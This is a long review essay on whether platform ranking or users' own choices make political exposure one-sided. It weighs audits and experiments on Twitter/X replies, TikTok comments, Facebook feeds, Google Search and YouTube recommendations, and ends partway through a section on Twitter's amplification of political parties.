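The gap was not wide among replies from strangers, although there were plenty of strangers on both sides for Twitter to choose from. It should have been wide there too if Twitter had been working out each reader's party and choosing agreeable replies to match. An and Joseph therefore attribute most of the gap to users' decisions about whom to follow, though Twitter decided to put followed accounts first. They suggest that researchers would do better to study why people make partisan choices online than to look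 for partisanship in recommendation algorithms.

They don't attribute all of it to this direct effect of follows. The gap of 2% or 3% among strangers' replies was statistically significant, and the accounts differed only in their follow lists, so Twitter must have been using those lists less directly as well. An and Joseph had anticipated that a platform could also use a follow list as a clue to a reader's tastes, even when none of the followed accounts has replied.

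Some of the indirect effect might have come from the rule about followed accounts rather than from anything Twitter had inferred about the reader. Twitter grouped replies into sub-conversations, so a stranger's reply might have risen because someone the reader followed had answered it.

The real gap among strangers is probably larger than 2% or 3%, because classifier errors shrink the measured gap. But they shrink the 10% gap in about the same proportion, so they don't undermine the comparison between the two.

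### How much weight the inference can bear

The difference between followed and unfollowed accounts is large and appears on both measures, so it is unlikely to be an artifact of the scoring. It is less clear how far it extends beyond these six accounts, or what it implies about ranking in general.

An and Joseph compared different people's pages under one ranking, so they learned how much a follow list changes what Twitter shows. They didn't test what the same Democrat would have seen with the replies in chronological order. The account that followed nobody is only a partial substitute for that test, since Twitter ranked the replies shown to that account too.

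The simulated accounts also gave Twitter very little data for ranking replies. People who reply to Trump have a history of likes, replies and mutes, but the four partisan accounts meant to represent them had none. An and Joseph acknowledge that partisan sorting could still occur for real users if Twitter ranks replies on other signals. The figure of 2% or 3% is therefore an estimate for a reader who follows people and does nothing else. It could be much higher for someone who likes every reply that insults the other party, and lower, or even reversed, for someone who enjoys arguing with opponents.

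An and Joseph used only one account of each type, so they also couldn't rule out accidental differences between accounts. If one of the six accounts had landed in a trial version of the reply ranking, it would have been shown different replies under every post, and adding more posts wouldn't have averaged out the difference. Such an accident could plausibly produce a gap of 2%, but it is less likely to explain the much larger gap among followed accounts.

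The follow lists were also out of date, because An and Joseph collected them in December 2018, about a year and a half before the audit. Anyone who became prominent in Trump's replies during 2019 would be missing, so a Republican with a current follow list might have found more than one familiar name per page.

The large gap appeared only for Trump, which An and Joseph attribute to how divisive he was. But his posts also drew far more replies. The panel sent 2.1 million replies to 11,381 of Trump's posts and 83,000 to 2,597 of Biden's, or about 185 per post for Trump and 32 for Biden. A busier thread is more likely to contain replies from accounts a reader follows, and it has more replies to rank. With only two politicians, we can't tell whether the gap came from the size of the threads or the divisiveness of the politician. An audit that included a divisive senator with a small following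 would help separate the two explanations.

An and Joseph dropped replies from accounts that Twitter had suspended, or that users had deleted, by early August 2020. This removed about 15% of the replies from May and June but only 3% of those collected in August. The 3% understates the loss, because replies from accounts suspended earlier, such as in 2019, had already disappeared before the August collection. If the suspended accounts were unusually partisan and Twitter mostly showed them to their own side, readers at the time saw a wider gap than An and Joseph measured.

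Finally, An and Joseph saw only the top ten replies, not the thousands below them, so they couldn't calculate how much the rule about followed accounts raised a reply. They had picked popular accounts for the simulated users to follow, and popular people's replies attract likes, so some would have reached the top for everybody. One followed reply per page is therefore weaker evidence of a strong boost than it seems, even when a post has thousands of replies. But Presler almost never appeared on the control accounts' pages, which suggests that popularity alone wasn't enough to put his replies at the top.

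The panel captured some of the replies available for Twitter to rank. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to reply to Trump, and Republicans were more likely to reply to Biden, so each politician's replies probably contained much hostility before Twitter ranked them. Comparing the party balance of the replies people sent with that of the replies Twitter displayed would have given an estimate of what ranking added, much as Kulshrestha and colleagues did for Twitter search.

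### How X orders replies now

Twitter already favored replies from followed accounts when ranked replies first came to its mobile app, as Digital Trends reported at the time. X's *About replies and mentions*, in the version online in November 2026, still gives the two reasons from 2020 for ranking a reply higher, and adds a third, that the person who wrote it subscribes to one of X's paid plans. X's *About conversations on X* gives the same three reasons.

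X has openly sold this advantage for some years. In October 2023 it introduced Premium+, a $16-a-month tier, and promised subscribers the "largest boost for your replies", according to Fortune (2023).

Priority for subscribers, unlike priority for followed accounts, favours the same people whoever is reading, so it can't by itself narrow a reader's view towards that reader's own side. But if subscribers lean towards one party, it would tilt the replies everyone sees towards that party. It could also change which strangers' replies appear. In An and Joseph's audit, strangers wrote about nine of every ten replies shown. Under the order X now describes, paying strangers would come ahead of all other strangers, whose replies might not reach the first page under a busy post.

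It is harder to say how strongly X now favours followed accounts. X describes the top group as replies from accounts the "viewer follows and root author has replied to", which could mean that a reply must meet both conditions or just one. If it must meet both, being followed would help only slightly, because few replies under a president's post would qualify. It seems more likely that one is enough, because X lists the two as separate signals elsewhere on the page.

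Within each group, X orders replies by predicted engagement. It reports that the most predictive inputs are facts about the reply itself, such as who wrote it and how many likes it has, which are the same for every reader. Facts about the reader, such as which posts they have liked, can improve the prediction when combined with these. If X's account is accurate, most people should see strangers' replies in a fairly similar order, which would fit the small gap that An and Joseph found among unfollowed accounts. However, X is the only source for this account and gives no numbers.

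X also scores whole branches of a conversation by averaging the scores of the replies in them, so a reply can rise or fall with the answers it attracts. It puts some replies behind a button labelled "Show probable spam", based partly on the author's past behaviour and partly on the text. If a classifier mistook one side's slogans for spam more often than the other's, it would hide more of that side's replies, and an auditor who saved only the visible replies would not know why they were missing.

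In July 2026, X began showing people's posts more often to their mutuals, which raises a question about how well these pages describe the system. *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes X's head of product, Nikita Bier, as saying that data on mutual follows had been "missing from the algo". That is odd if X was already putting followed accounts at the top of the replies. The two statements may be compatible, because Bier was describing how widely X shows a person's posts to their friends, and friends who never see a post can't reply to it, however high X would have ranked their replies. If that is what happened, the change mostly affects replies to ordinary users, and much less those under a politician's post, since a politician follows few of the people who read it.

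Auditors could use X's option to sort replies by newest as a baseline, which An and Joseph did not do. The same account could open the same post twice, once with X's ranking and once sorted by newest, and any difference between the two pages would come from the ranking.

### TikTok comments without any follows

In March 2026, Yan and Wu published an audit of TikTok comments using accounts that followed nobody and liked nothing, partly because the researchers didn't want to inflate anyone's follower or like counts. TikTok had no followed accounts to put first, so any political sorting had to come from what the accounts had searched for and watched. The audit therefore tested the indirect kind of personalisation, of which An and Joseph had found only a little.

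Yan and Wu created 25 accounts posing as people aged 22 to 25. They trained ten to lean left and ten to lean right, and left five untrained. The training channels came in pairs of similar type:

| Type of channel | Left-leaning accounts watched | Right-leaning accounts watched |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Kamala Harris | Donald Trump |
| Cable news | CNN | Fox News |
| Cable news | MSNBC | Newsmax |
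| Independent media | Democracy Now! | The Daily Wire |
| Commentator | David Pakman | Ben Shapiro |

Each account divided its 50 training videos a day equally among its five channels. Yan and Wu also roughly matched the channels by number of followers, so that TikTok would not be responding to one side's greater popularity.

The researchers needed to test whether the training had worked without playing the recommended videos, because watching them would have trained the accounts further. TikTok plays a video as soon as it loads, so they requested each account's list of recommendations and ended the session before anything played. They collected about 60 videos per account and labelled their politics by hand. On a sample that both researchers labelled, their agreement was 0.91 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

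Seventeen of the 20 trained accounts passed, four of them only after one or two extra days of training. For the right-leaning accounts, 41% of recommended videos leaned right and 6% leaned left, and the left-leaning accounts got almost the reverse. TikTok was already giving the two groups very different feeds before any account opened a comment section, so if the groups then saw the same comments, a failure to detect their interests wouldn't explain it.

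For the test, Yan and Wu wanted comment threads that included both left- and right-leaning comments. They started with election videos that politically central channels had posted in the month before the November 2024 election. They sampled 50 comments from each video that had at least that many, and kept the video only if at least a quarter of the sample leaned left and at least a quarter leaned right. This left 67 videos, and the collection worked for 65 of them. They recorded the first 50 comments that each of the 17 trained and five untrained accounts were shown, and used the top ten in the main analysis.

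To compare which comments two accounts saw, Yan and Wu used the Jaccard distance:

distance = 1 − (comments on both lists ÷ comments on either list)

The average distance between two accounts' lists of ten comments was below 0.08 for every video. Two lists that differ by a single comment share nine of 11 distinct comments, which gives a distance of 1 − 9/11, or 0.18, so more than half of the pairs of accounts must have seen exactly the same ten comments. Left-leaning and right-leaning accounts differed no more from each other than accounts with the same politics did.

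This is strong evidence that TikTok wasn't hiding opposing comments from either side, at least on these videos in April 2025. But on more than a quarter of the videos, the order of the comments differed noticeably between the groups.

Yan and Wu found that the order of comments differed more between left-leaning and right-leaning accounts when one side's comments were well ahead of the other's. The gap between trained and untrained accounts was larger when there were more comments and when a few of them collected most of the likes. The link with the number of comments suggests that busier threads allow a ranking to personalise more, as Trump's threads may have done in 2020. But the number of comments did not predict the gap between left and right, so the TikTok results don't settle why replies under Trump's posts were more divided than those under Biden's.

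To find out whether the different orders favoured users' own side, Yan and Wu hand-labelled 4,256 comments on the 14 videos with the strongest reordering. On nine of these, one side's comments were so dominant that reordering could hardly change the political mix users saw. The other five videos were all from C-SPAN, the American broadcaster that televises Congress.

On one of the five videos, right-leaning accounts saw more right-leaning comments near the very top of the list than left-leaning accounts did. On two others, they saw more at the sixth or seventh position. Left-leaning comments showed no such consistency. At the fourth position, left-leaning accounts saw more of them on one video, and right-leaning accounts saw more on another.

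This is weak evidence for a filter bubble. Testing ten positions on five videos for two kinds of comment takes 100 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about five would be significant by chance. The researchers also picked these videos because the two groups saw the comments in different orders, so some differences at particular positions were likely regardless of politics. The most suggestive result is that right-leaning comments moved in the direction a filter bubble predicts on three videos. If each video were equally likely to go either way, that would happen one time in eight. Yan and Wu call this part of the study exploratory.

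They suggest a reason why only the right-leaning accounts showed a pattern. Of the comments they labelled, 41.9% leaned left and 34.8% leaned right. A left-leaning user would find plenty of agreeable comments in any order, but TikTok would have to move such comments up for a right-leaning user to find as many. This is plausible and could be tested on videos where most comments lean right. The pattern should then appear for left-leaning accounts instead.

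The TikTok audit supports only half of the argument that users' choices explain most of the one-sidedness. It indicates that ranking did little to change which comments people saw, but it can't show that follows account for the rest, because none of its accounts followed anyone. The videos were also more than five months old, so their comment sections had settled, and TikTok may reorder the comments on a breaking story much more. Yan and Wu expect their results to understate personalisation for real users, citing earlier research in which following an account affected TikTok's feed more than liking or watching did. Someone who follows Fox News and likes the comments under its videos might well see comments in a more partisan order than any of the 17 trained accounts did.

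## What people are shown against what they click: Facebook, Google Search and YouTube

Replies to politicians' posts are a small part of what people read online. The argument that users' own choices narrow their reading also rests on studies of feeds, search results and video recommendations, where researchers compare what a person could have seen, what the platform showed them and what they clicked. The share of cross-partisan items should fall mostly between the first and second stages if ranking narrows people's reading, and mostly between the second and third if people narrow it themselves.

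### Friends, ranking and clicks on Facebook in 2014

Facebook researchers Bakshy, Messing and Adamic were the first to measure all three stages. Their 2015 paper, *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, covered 10.1 million American users who stated their politics on their profiles. The researchers scored 226,000 news stories by the average politics of the people who shared them, so a story shared mostly by conservatives counted as conservative regardless of its content.

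In *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (2015), a post on the company's research site, the same three researchers gave the share of news stories that were cross-partisan at each stage between July 2014 and January 2015:

| Stage | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by the person's friends | 23% | 34% |
| Appeared in the person's feed | 22% | 33% |
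| Clicked | 20% | 29% |

Friend networks reduced the cross-partisan share the most, especially for liberals, for whom it roughly halved. Ranking reduced it by about one percentage point on each side. Users' choices about what to click reduced it by another two points for liberals and four for conservatives.

Bakshy and colleagues concluded that people's own choices limited how much they saw of the other side more than ranking did. That is true of conservatives. Facebook was 5% less likely to show them a cross-partisan story their friends had shared than a co-partisan one, and they were 17% less likely to click on a cross-partisan story once it appeared. For liberals, ranking had the larger effect, at 8% compared with 6% for clicks. The conclusion holds for liberals only if their choice of friends is counted too, and people mostly acquire Facebook friends through school, family and work, not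 by picking sources of news.

Friends gave the Facebook users in the study 3.8 billion chances to see a news story, and the story appeared on screen in 903 million of those cases, or 24%. Ranking and how far people scrolled together removed the other 76%. Ranking still had only a small effect on the balance of what people saw, because stories from both sides were removed at almost the same rate.

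Only 9% of American users stated their politics on Facebook, and they may well choose friends and click differently from everyone else. Critics also objected to how the researchers compared users' choices with the algorithm. Messing (2023), in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, accepted that this comparison had ignored Facebook's friend recommendations and, more broadly, how much a site's design steers what people do there.

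The figures are also old, and the feed has changed. The study covered only stories that friends shared, but in spring 2026 more than a third of views in the American Feed came from sources the user had no connection to. A user's circle of friends can't explain which of those posts were available to be shown.

### Counting websites or counting stories

*Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023) used aggregated data on 208 million American Facebook users during the 2020 election. It compared the political news users could have seen with what they saw and what they engaged with.

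They measured segregation, meaning how little the news audiences of conservatives and liberals overlap. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro had developed the measure for news websites:

segregation = average conservative share of the audience for what conservatives see − the same average for what liberals see

Segregation is 0 if both sides see the same things and 1 if they have nothing in common. González-Bailón and colleagues reported that it was high and rose from the potential audience to the exposed audience, and again to the engaged audience. They also found a substantial amount of news that only conservatives consumed.

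Segregation rose from the potential to the exposed audience, as it would in a filter bubble, but Messing pointed out that this happened only when the researchers grouped news by website. When they treated each story separately, segregation was about the same before and after ranking.

Measured segregation can depend on whether audiences are grouped by website or by story. Suppose a newspaper's website runs two stories. Eighty conservatives and 20 liberals see the first, and 20 conservatives and 80 liberals see the second. The website's audience as a whole is half conservative, so segregation by website is 0. When audiences are grouped by story, the average conservative sees a story whose audience is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 conservative, while the figure for the average liberal is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Segregation by story is the difference, 0.36.

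Segregation by website can also rise after ranking even when the stories in people's feeds are no more one-sided than before. YouTube and Reddit count as mixed websites because they host material from every side. If ranking moves links to them down the feed, a larger share of the links people see comes from websites with a clear leaning, which raises the figure. Messing offered this as one possible explanation for the discrepancy.

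Story figures reflect what people read better than website figures do. Crooked Timber's *Unbundling and Abundance* noted that the middle group with mixed news diets disappears when one counts stories, while the conservative-only group gets much larger and a sizeable liberal-only group emerges. Americans' political news on Facebook was therefore more one-sided than the website figures suggested, but on average ranking didn't make it more so.

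That average combines two opposite changes, which González-Bailón pointed out to Messing after reading a draft. After ranking, segregation by story rose slightly among posts by users and pages but fell among posts in Facebook groups. Ranking may therefore have narrowed the feeds of people who belonged to no groups and broadened those of keen group members.

Messing also noticed that ranking seemed to show more liberal news to both liberals and conservatives. He thought conservative posts were probably more likely to break Facebook's rules, or to come close enough for Facebook to reduce their reach.

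None of this measures Facebook's effect on the potential audience. The company also recommends friends, pages and groups, and González-Bailón and colleagues acknowledged that these recommendations shape the pool of posts before ranking begins.

### Taking the ranking away

A stage-by-stage comparison requires knowing what was in the pool. An experiment can avoid that problem by giving similar people different rankings. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Like the work on segregation, the experiment was a collaboration between Meta's researchers and independent academics, which Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, called remarkable.

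People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

According to Messing, the ranked feed contained a larger share of posts from both like-minded and opposing sources than the chronological feed did, and a smaller share from mixed sources. In an invented example, a chronological feed might be 40% like-minded, 40% mixed and 20% opposing, while the ranked feed is 50% like-minded, 25% mixed and 25% opposing. The larger like-minded share fits the filter bubble claim, but the person also sees more of the other side.

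These figures cover all posts, including non-political ones such as holiday photos. Messing found in the paper's supplement that ranking reduced the political posts people saw from like-minded sources. This is weaker evidence against a filter bubble than it seems, because ranking reduced political posts in general. People could have seen fewer posts from their own side without the balance between the sides changing.

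After three months, Guess and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in how polarised they were, how much they knew about politics or what they thought of the other party. These results concern the feed's effects on people, not how one-sided the feed was. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that the experiment couldn't capture how ranking changes what people post, since everybody else on Facebook carried on as before. The experiment also couldn't undo follows that people had made while using the ranked feed. This matters because an experiment on X found that switching ranking on lastingly changed whom people followed.

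In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected more specifically to the ranked feed used as the comparison, pointing out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking during the experiment. Meta designed these "break-glass" measures to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election. Guess and colleagues didn't report them, so a reader could easily mistake the study's ranked feed for Facebook's normal one.

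Guess and colleagues found that untrustworthy content took up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological feed. In a different Meta dataset covering more than a thousand news sources, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021. They concluded that the emergency changes might account for a considerable part of the 40.9% difference.

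If the changes caused the whole 24% drop and were in force from election day, which covers 51 of the experiment's 91 days, then without them the untrustworthy share would have been about 32% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If they were in force for all 91 days, it would have been about 22% lower without them. Under these assumptions, the objection makes the effect smaller but doesn't reverse it. The estimates are rough because Guess and colleagues judged trustworthiness by reports against the user who posted, while Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news outlets.

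Guess and colleagues acknowledged in the original paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. This partly answers the objection, but readers can't learn from it that the ranking changed halfway through. The change also matters for filter bubbles if the outlets that Meta demoted were strongly partisan. The ranked feed would then have been less one-sided than usual in those weeks, and the experiment would understate how much Facebook's ranking normally narrows what people see.

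### What Google showed and what people followed

Google Search works without friends or follows, but the user chooses the query. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, asked volunteers to install a browser extension that saved the results pages they saw during the 2018 and 2020 US elections. The researchers also recorded which results people opened and which sites they visited in general. In 2020 they collected 227,659 results pages from 459 people.

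They scored each news website from −1, if only Democrats on Twitter shared it, to +1, if only Republicans did. Results near the top of a page counted for more. They then subtracted the average score for strong Democrats from the average for strong Republicans:

| Partisan gap | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News that Google showed | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News results people followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
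| All news sites people visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

For comparison, the New York Times and the Washington Post are 0.026 apart on this scale. In 2020, strong Republicans and strong Democrats differed only slightly more than that in what Google showed them, but two and a half times as much in the links they followed.

The gap in the news that Google showed combines the effects of everything that gives two people different results, including their queries, location, age and any personalisation by politics. The total gap is small, so the effect of personalisation is probably small too, unless other effects offset it. When Robertson and colleagues controlled for people's queries, the difference between strong Republicans and independents in 2020 was no longer significant. Older people saw more right-leaning news, whatever their party.

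The gap in what people followed came mostly from strong Republicans. After accounting for search queries, they followed more right-leaning results than independents in both years, while strong Democrats didn't differ significantly from independents in either year. The 2023 version of the study used slightly smaller samples and reached the same conclusions, according to Northeastern University.

This is good evidence against a strong filter bubble on Google Search in those two years, but weaker evidence that users' choices explain the rest. The bottom row of the table counts every visit to a news site, including those that began with a link in a Facebook or Twitter feed, so some of what looks like choice may reflect other platforms' ranking. The scores also apply to whole websites, so if Google showed a Democrat and a Republican different stories from the same newspaper, the researchers would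 have recorded no difference.

Quartz quoted a warning from Robertson and colleagues that some participants did see highly partisan and unreliable news in their Google results. This was uncommon. At least one unreliable site appeared on about 2% of the average participant's results pages in 2018 and 0.7% in 2020.

Search may even mix audiences that would otherwise stay apart. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) compared people who reached news sites through Google with those who arrived in other ways. The researchers placed participants on a 0-to-10 political scale and calculated how widely each site's visitors were spread along it. The average variance was 3.59 for visitors from Google and 2.92 for the others. This doesn't show that any one person read a wider range of news, since a site can gain visitors from both sides while each of them reads nothing else. People may also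 use Google for topics other than those they follow at their favourite sites.

### Copying a real viewer on YouTube

People can click only on what they have found, so a record of clicks doesn't show what they would have watched without recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) approached this problem in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, using simulated accounts that first copy a real person and then stop copying.

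The histories came from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing the audience research company Nielsen recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. The researchers picked 125 histories of 120 videos each. Thirty-two belonged to people who watched almost only centrist news, and 93 to people whose news viewing was mostly far-right. Such histories made up 1.12% of the total, so a random sample would have contained hardly any.

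In early 2023, they ran four accounts for each history. All four watched the person's first 60 videos in the same order, which gave YouTube the same information about each of them. For the next 60 videos, the accounts separated:

- One account kept watching what the real person had watched.
- One always took the top recommendation beside the current video.
- One picked at random from the top 30 recommendations beside the video.
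- One picked at random from the top 15 recommendations on the homepage.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues then calculated

preference = partisanship of the real person's videos − partisanship of the videos that a recommendation-following account watched

A positive result means the person watched more partisan videos than YouTube's recommendations would have supplied. The result was close to zero for centrists and positive for far-right viewers, and it was largest for those who watched the most far-right videos. In a regression that accounted for viewing history, the estimates were 0.047 for the homepage, 0.029 for the top recommendation and 0.016 for random picks beside the video. These are modest compared with the standard deviation across videos of 0.08. A further run with far-left viewers gave similar results.

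Earlier research had found that people who watch several far-right videos in a row tend to watch more of them afterwards. This could mean that YouTube responds to such a binge by recommending too many similar videos. But in tests with the same design, the accounts that followed recommendations after a binge watched videos that were less partisan than those the real person went on to watch, so it seems more likely that a binge reflects a change in what the person wants.

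Hosseinmardi and colleagues also tested how quickly YouTube adjusts when someone's viewing habits change. Accounts that had copied a far-right viewer for 30 videos switched to copying a centrist. Within about 30 more videos, far-right recommendations had almost vanished from the sidebar. The homepage also became neutral on average, but a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90 videos. The homepage adjusted more slowly for accounts that had copied the far-right viewer for 120 videos before switching. YouTube was evidently personalising recommendations by political taste, but the recommendations changed fairly quickly when the accounts' viewing did.

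The word "preference" is a problem in this formula because the real viewers used YouTube with its recommendations, so YouTube had suggested some of the videos in their histories. The experiment therefore compares always following recommendations with a person's usual mix of recommendations, searches and links. It doesn't compare YouTube with and without ranking, or show whether a click expresses a preference.

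Some of the moderation may also have little to do with politics. Real histories contain many kinds of videos, and an account that picks recommendations at random can easily drift from a far-right commentator to cookery. If the cookery channel scores close to zero, the account's average falls even though YouTube hasn't shown it any moderate or opposing politics.

### Why another audit found agreeable recommendations

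An even larger audit seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 simulated accounts in five groups, from very left to very right. Each account watched 100 videos from its own category for 30 seconds each. The researchers then recorded its homepage and had it follow the recommended next video 20 times in a row.

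They scored videos by who shared them on Twitter. For the people who had tweeted a video, they counted how many well-known left-wing accounts (*L*) and right-wing accounts (*R*) those people followed:

slant = (*R* − *L*) ÷ (*R* + *L*)

The first video on the YouTube homepage leaned left for 77% of the very-left accounts and right for 81.7% of the very-right ones. Of the first eight videos, about what fits on the screen, 57.2% leaned left for the very-left accounts and 68.7% leaned right for the very-right ones. Both groups were also shown videos from the other side, which made up 23% of the eight for the very-left accounts and about 14% for the very-right ones.

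As the accounts followed one recommendation after another, the share of very-left videos stayed about the same for the very-left accounts. For the very-right accounts, the share of very-right videos jumped by about 70% at the first step, then fell to 37% above its starting level by the 20th. Videos that matched an account's politics barely became more extreme, moving from +0.77 to +0.79 for the very-right accounts and from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very-left ones.

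The share of recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had listed as conspiratorial, radical or otherwise problematic rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth. Although this share is small, 36% of the accounts were shown at least one such recommendation along the way.

The two audits disagree less than their conclusions suggest, mainly because they use different baselines. Haroon and colleagues compared accounts with different politics and found that YouTube recommends each side a good deal of content like what it has already watched. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared recommendations with what the same person went on to watch. As an invented example, suppose a far-right viewer's own viewing is 90% right-leaning, their recommendations are 60% right-leaning, and a homepage with no personalisation would be 40% right-leaning. YouTube then narrows what this person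 sees compared with an unpersonalised homepage, but broadens it compared with what they would watch anyway.

Haroon and colleagues also found the second pattern in their data. Their accounts' homepages were less one-sided than the videos the accounts had watched in training. On a measure where 1 means the recommendations matched the training videos exactly and 0 means training made no difference, the first homepage video scored 0.58 and the first eight scored 0.36.

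The accounts' histories also differed. Haroon and colleagues gave each account 100 political videos from a single category, a far more uniform history than most people have. This makes it easier to detect whether YouTube responds to politics at all, but probably exaggerates the response an ordinary partisan would get. Hosseinmardi and colleagues criticised such audits for assuming more extreme content than any real user watches.

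The scoring methods may explain some of the remaining difference. Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave every video on a channel the same score. This has the same problem as scoring news by website, because a channel can carry both partisan and moderate videos. Haroon and colleagues scored videos individually, but only when the people who tweeted them followed more than a dozen well-known partisan accounts. That rule leaves out most cookery videos, for example, so their percentages describe the political part of YouTube's recommendations, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues averaged over a much wider range of videos.

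Part of what Haroon and colleagues found on the right looks like a partisan tilt rather than a filter bubble. Accounts trained on centrist videos saw a right-leaning video first 44% of the time and a centrist one 30% of the time. In a smaller test, accounts trained on equal numbers of very-left and very-right videos got heavily right-leaning homepages. But *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, an audit with 360 accounts, found the opposite tilt. The two audits may disagree because they label videos differently. That wouldn't undermine the narrowing, which Haroon and colleagues saw on both the left and the right with one set of labels.

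### Changing the recommendations and watching people choose

Simulated accounts follow rules, so they can't show how people respond when recommendations become more one-sided. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website resembling YouTube and ran four experiments on it between 2021 and 2024, with 8,883 participants in total. The first used videos about gun control, and the others used videos about the minimum wage.

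In the first three experiments, each person began with one video, then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five in all. For half the participants, two of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched and two took the opposite side. For the rest, three took the same side and one took the opposite side. Liberals and conservatives began with a video from their own side, and moderates began with one from either side.

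The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Liberals chose 6 percentage points more liberal videos than with balanced recommendations, and conservatives chose 12 points fewer. Someone choosing at random would have moved by about 12 points. Three of every four recommended videos were on the same side as the last one watched, so a random chooser who began with a liberal video would have a 75% chance of choosing a liberal video next. That chance would fall to 62.5%, 56.3% and 53.1% over the following three choices, because switching sides also switches the slant of the next four recommendations. The four chances average 61.7%, compared with 50% under balanced recommendations.

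Whichever recommendations they got, liberals and conservatives watched between 4.1 and 5.3 points more videos from their own side than if they had chosen at random. In these experiments, people's politics therefore affected their viewing less than the recommendations did, which counts against the view that users' choices explain most of the one-sidedness.

The comparison can understate the role of users' choices, because the researchers decided how slanted to make the recommendations, and a weaker slant would have had a smaller effect. Participants also saw only a thumbnail, the channel name and the view count. In a separate test, people could guess a video's side from these more often than chance, but with very uneven success. On YouTube itself, regular viewers know many of the channels and can search for what they want.

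Changing what people watched mostly didn't change their opinions. Liu and colleagues asked participants about the issue a week before the session and right after it, and scored their answers from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The experiments were large enough to detect changes of 0.02 to 0.04. In most comparisons, opinions didn't differ significantly between people shown slanted recommendations and those shown balanced ones. Both exceptions were in the third experiment, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who began with a conservative video 0.05 to the right.

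In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed series of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The escalation made no detectable difference to their opinions. Moderates responded slightly to which side the videos took, so the experiment could detect some persuasion.

Sessions in the first three experiments lasted 23 minutes on average, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out effects that build up over months or occur only in a small, susceptible group. The website also based its recommendations only on the last video watched. A single session can't reproduce how choices and recommendations keep shaping each other over a year on YouTube.

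## The case that ranking adds a partisan tilt: Twitter, X and TikTok feeds

Most of the research on Facebook, Google and YouTube examined whether a platform shows people too much of their own side. Other researchers argue that ranking adds a partisan tilt. If the tilt appears when only the ranking changes, users' choices can't explain it. These researchers can accept that follows matter more than ranking overall, because they need to show only that the feed is still tilted when follows are held fixed.

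Audits of Twitter, X and TikTok between 2020 and 2024 mostly found a rightward tilt. Their results are now out of date, particularly for X, which has since rewritten its ranking.

### Twitter's experiment on its own users

When Twitter began ranking its home feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared this group, which had nearly 2 million accounts active each day, with a random 4% who had the ranked feed. Most of the researchers worked at Twitter, so they could see which tweets had appeared on people's screens. They counted a tweet as seen if at least half of it was visible for half a second.

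Their measure of amplification compares how many people in each group saw at least one tweet from a given set:

amplification = (share of the ranked group who saw one ÷ share of the chronological group who saw one) − 1

If 10% of the chronological group and 15% of the ranked group saw a tweet by a senator, the senator's amplification is 50%. Zero means ranking made no difference, and 200% means it tripled the audience.

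Huszár and colleagues applied this to 3,634 accounts belonging to members of seven national legislatures, using tweets from 1 April to 15 August 2020. In each country they compared the main party of the left with the main party of the right:

| Country | Left | Right | Which party ranking amplified more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Liberals | Conservatives | Right (167% against 43%) |
| United Kingdom | Labour | Conservatives | Right (176% against 112%) |
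| United States | Democrats | Republicans | Right |
| Japan | Constitutional Democrats | Liberal Democrats | Right |
| France | Socialists | Republicans | Right |
| Spain | Socialists | People's Party | Right |
| Germany | Social Democrats | Christian Democrats | No significant difference |

Ranking increased the reach of all these parties, partly because the ranked feed also included tweets from accounts the user didn't follow, such as tweets that a followed account had liked. The tilt is the difference between the parties' gains. In Canada, ranking multiplied the Conservatives' audience by 2.67 and the Liberals' by 1.43, so the Conservatives gained 87% relative to the Liberals. In the United Kingdom, the Conservatives gained 30% relative to Labour.

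Being in government doesn't explain the pattern. The Conservatives governed in the United Kingdom but were in opposition in Canada, and leaving out top government officials made little difference to the results for either country. Twitter also generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones in the same country.

### Parties gained but their politicians did not

When Huszár and colleagues looked at politicians individually, they no longer found a significant link between amplification and party in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. Individual politicians' amplification ranged from below zero to 400%.

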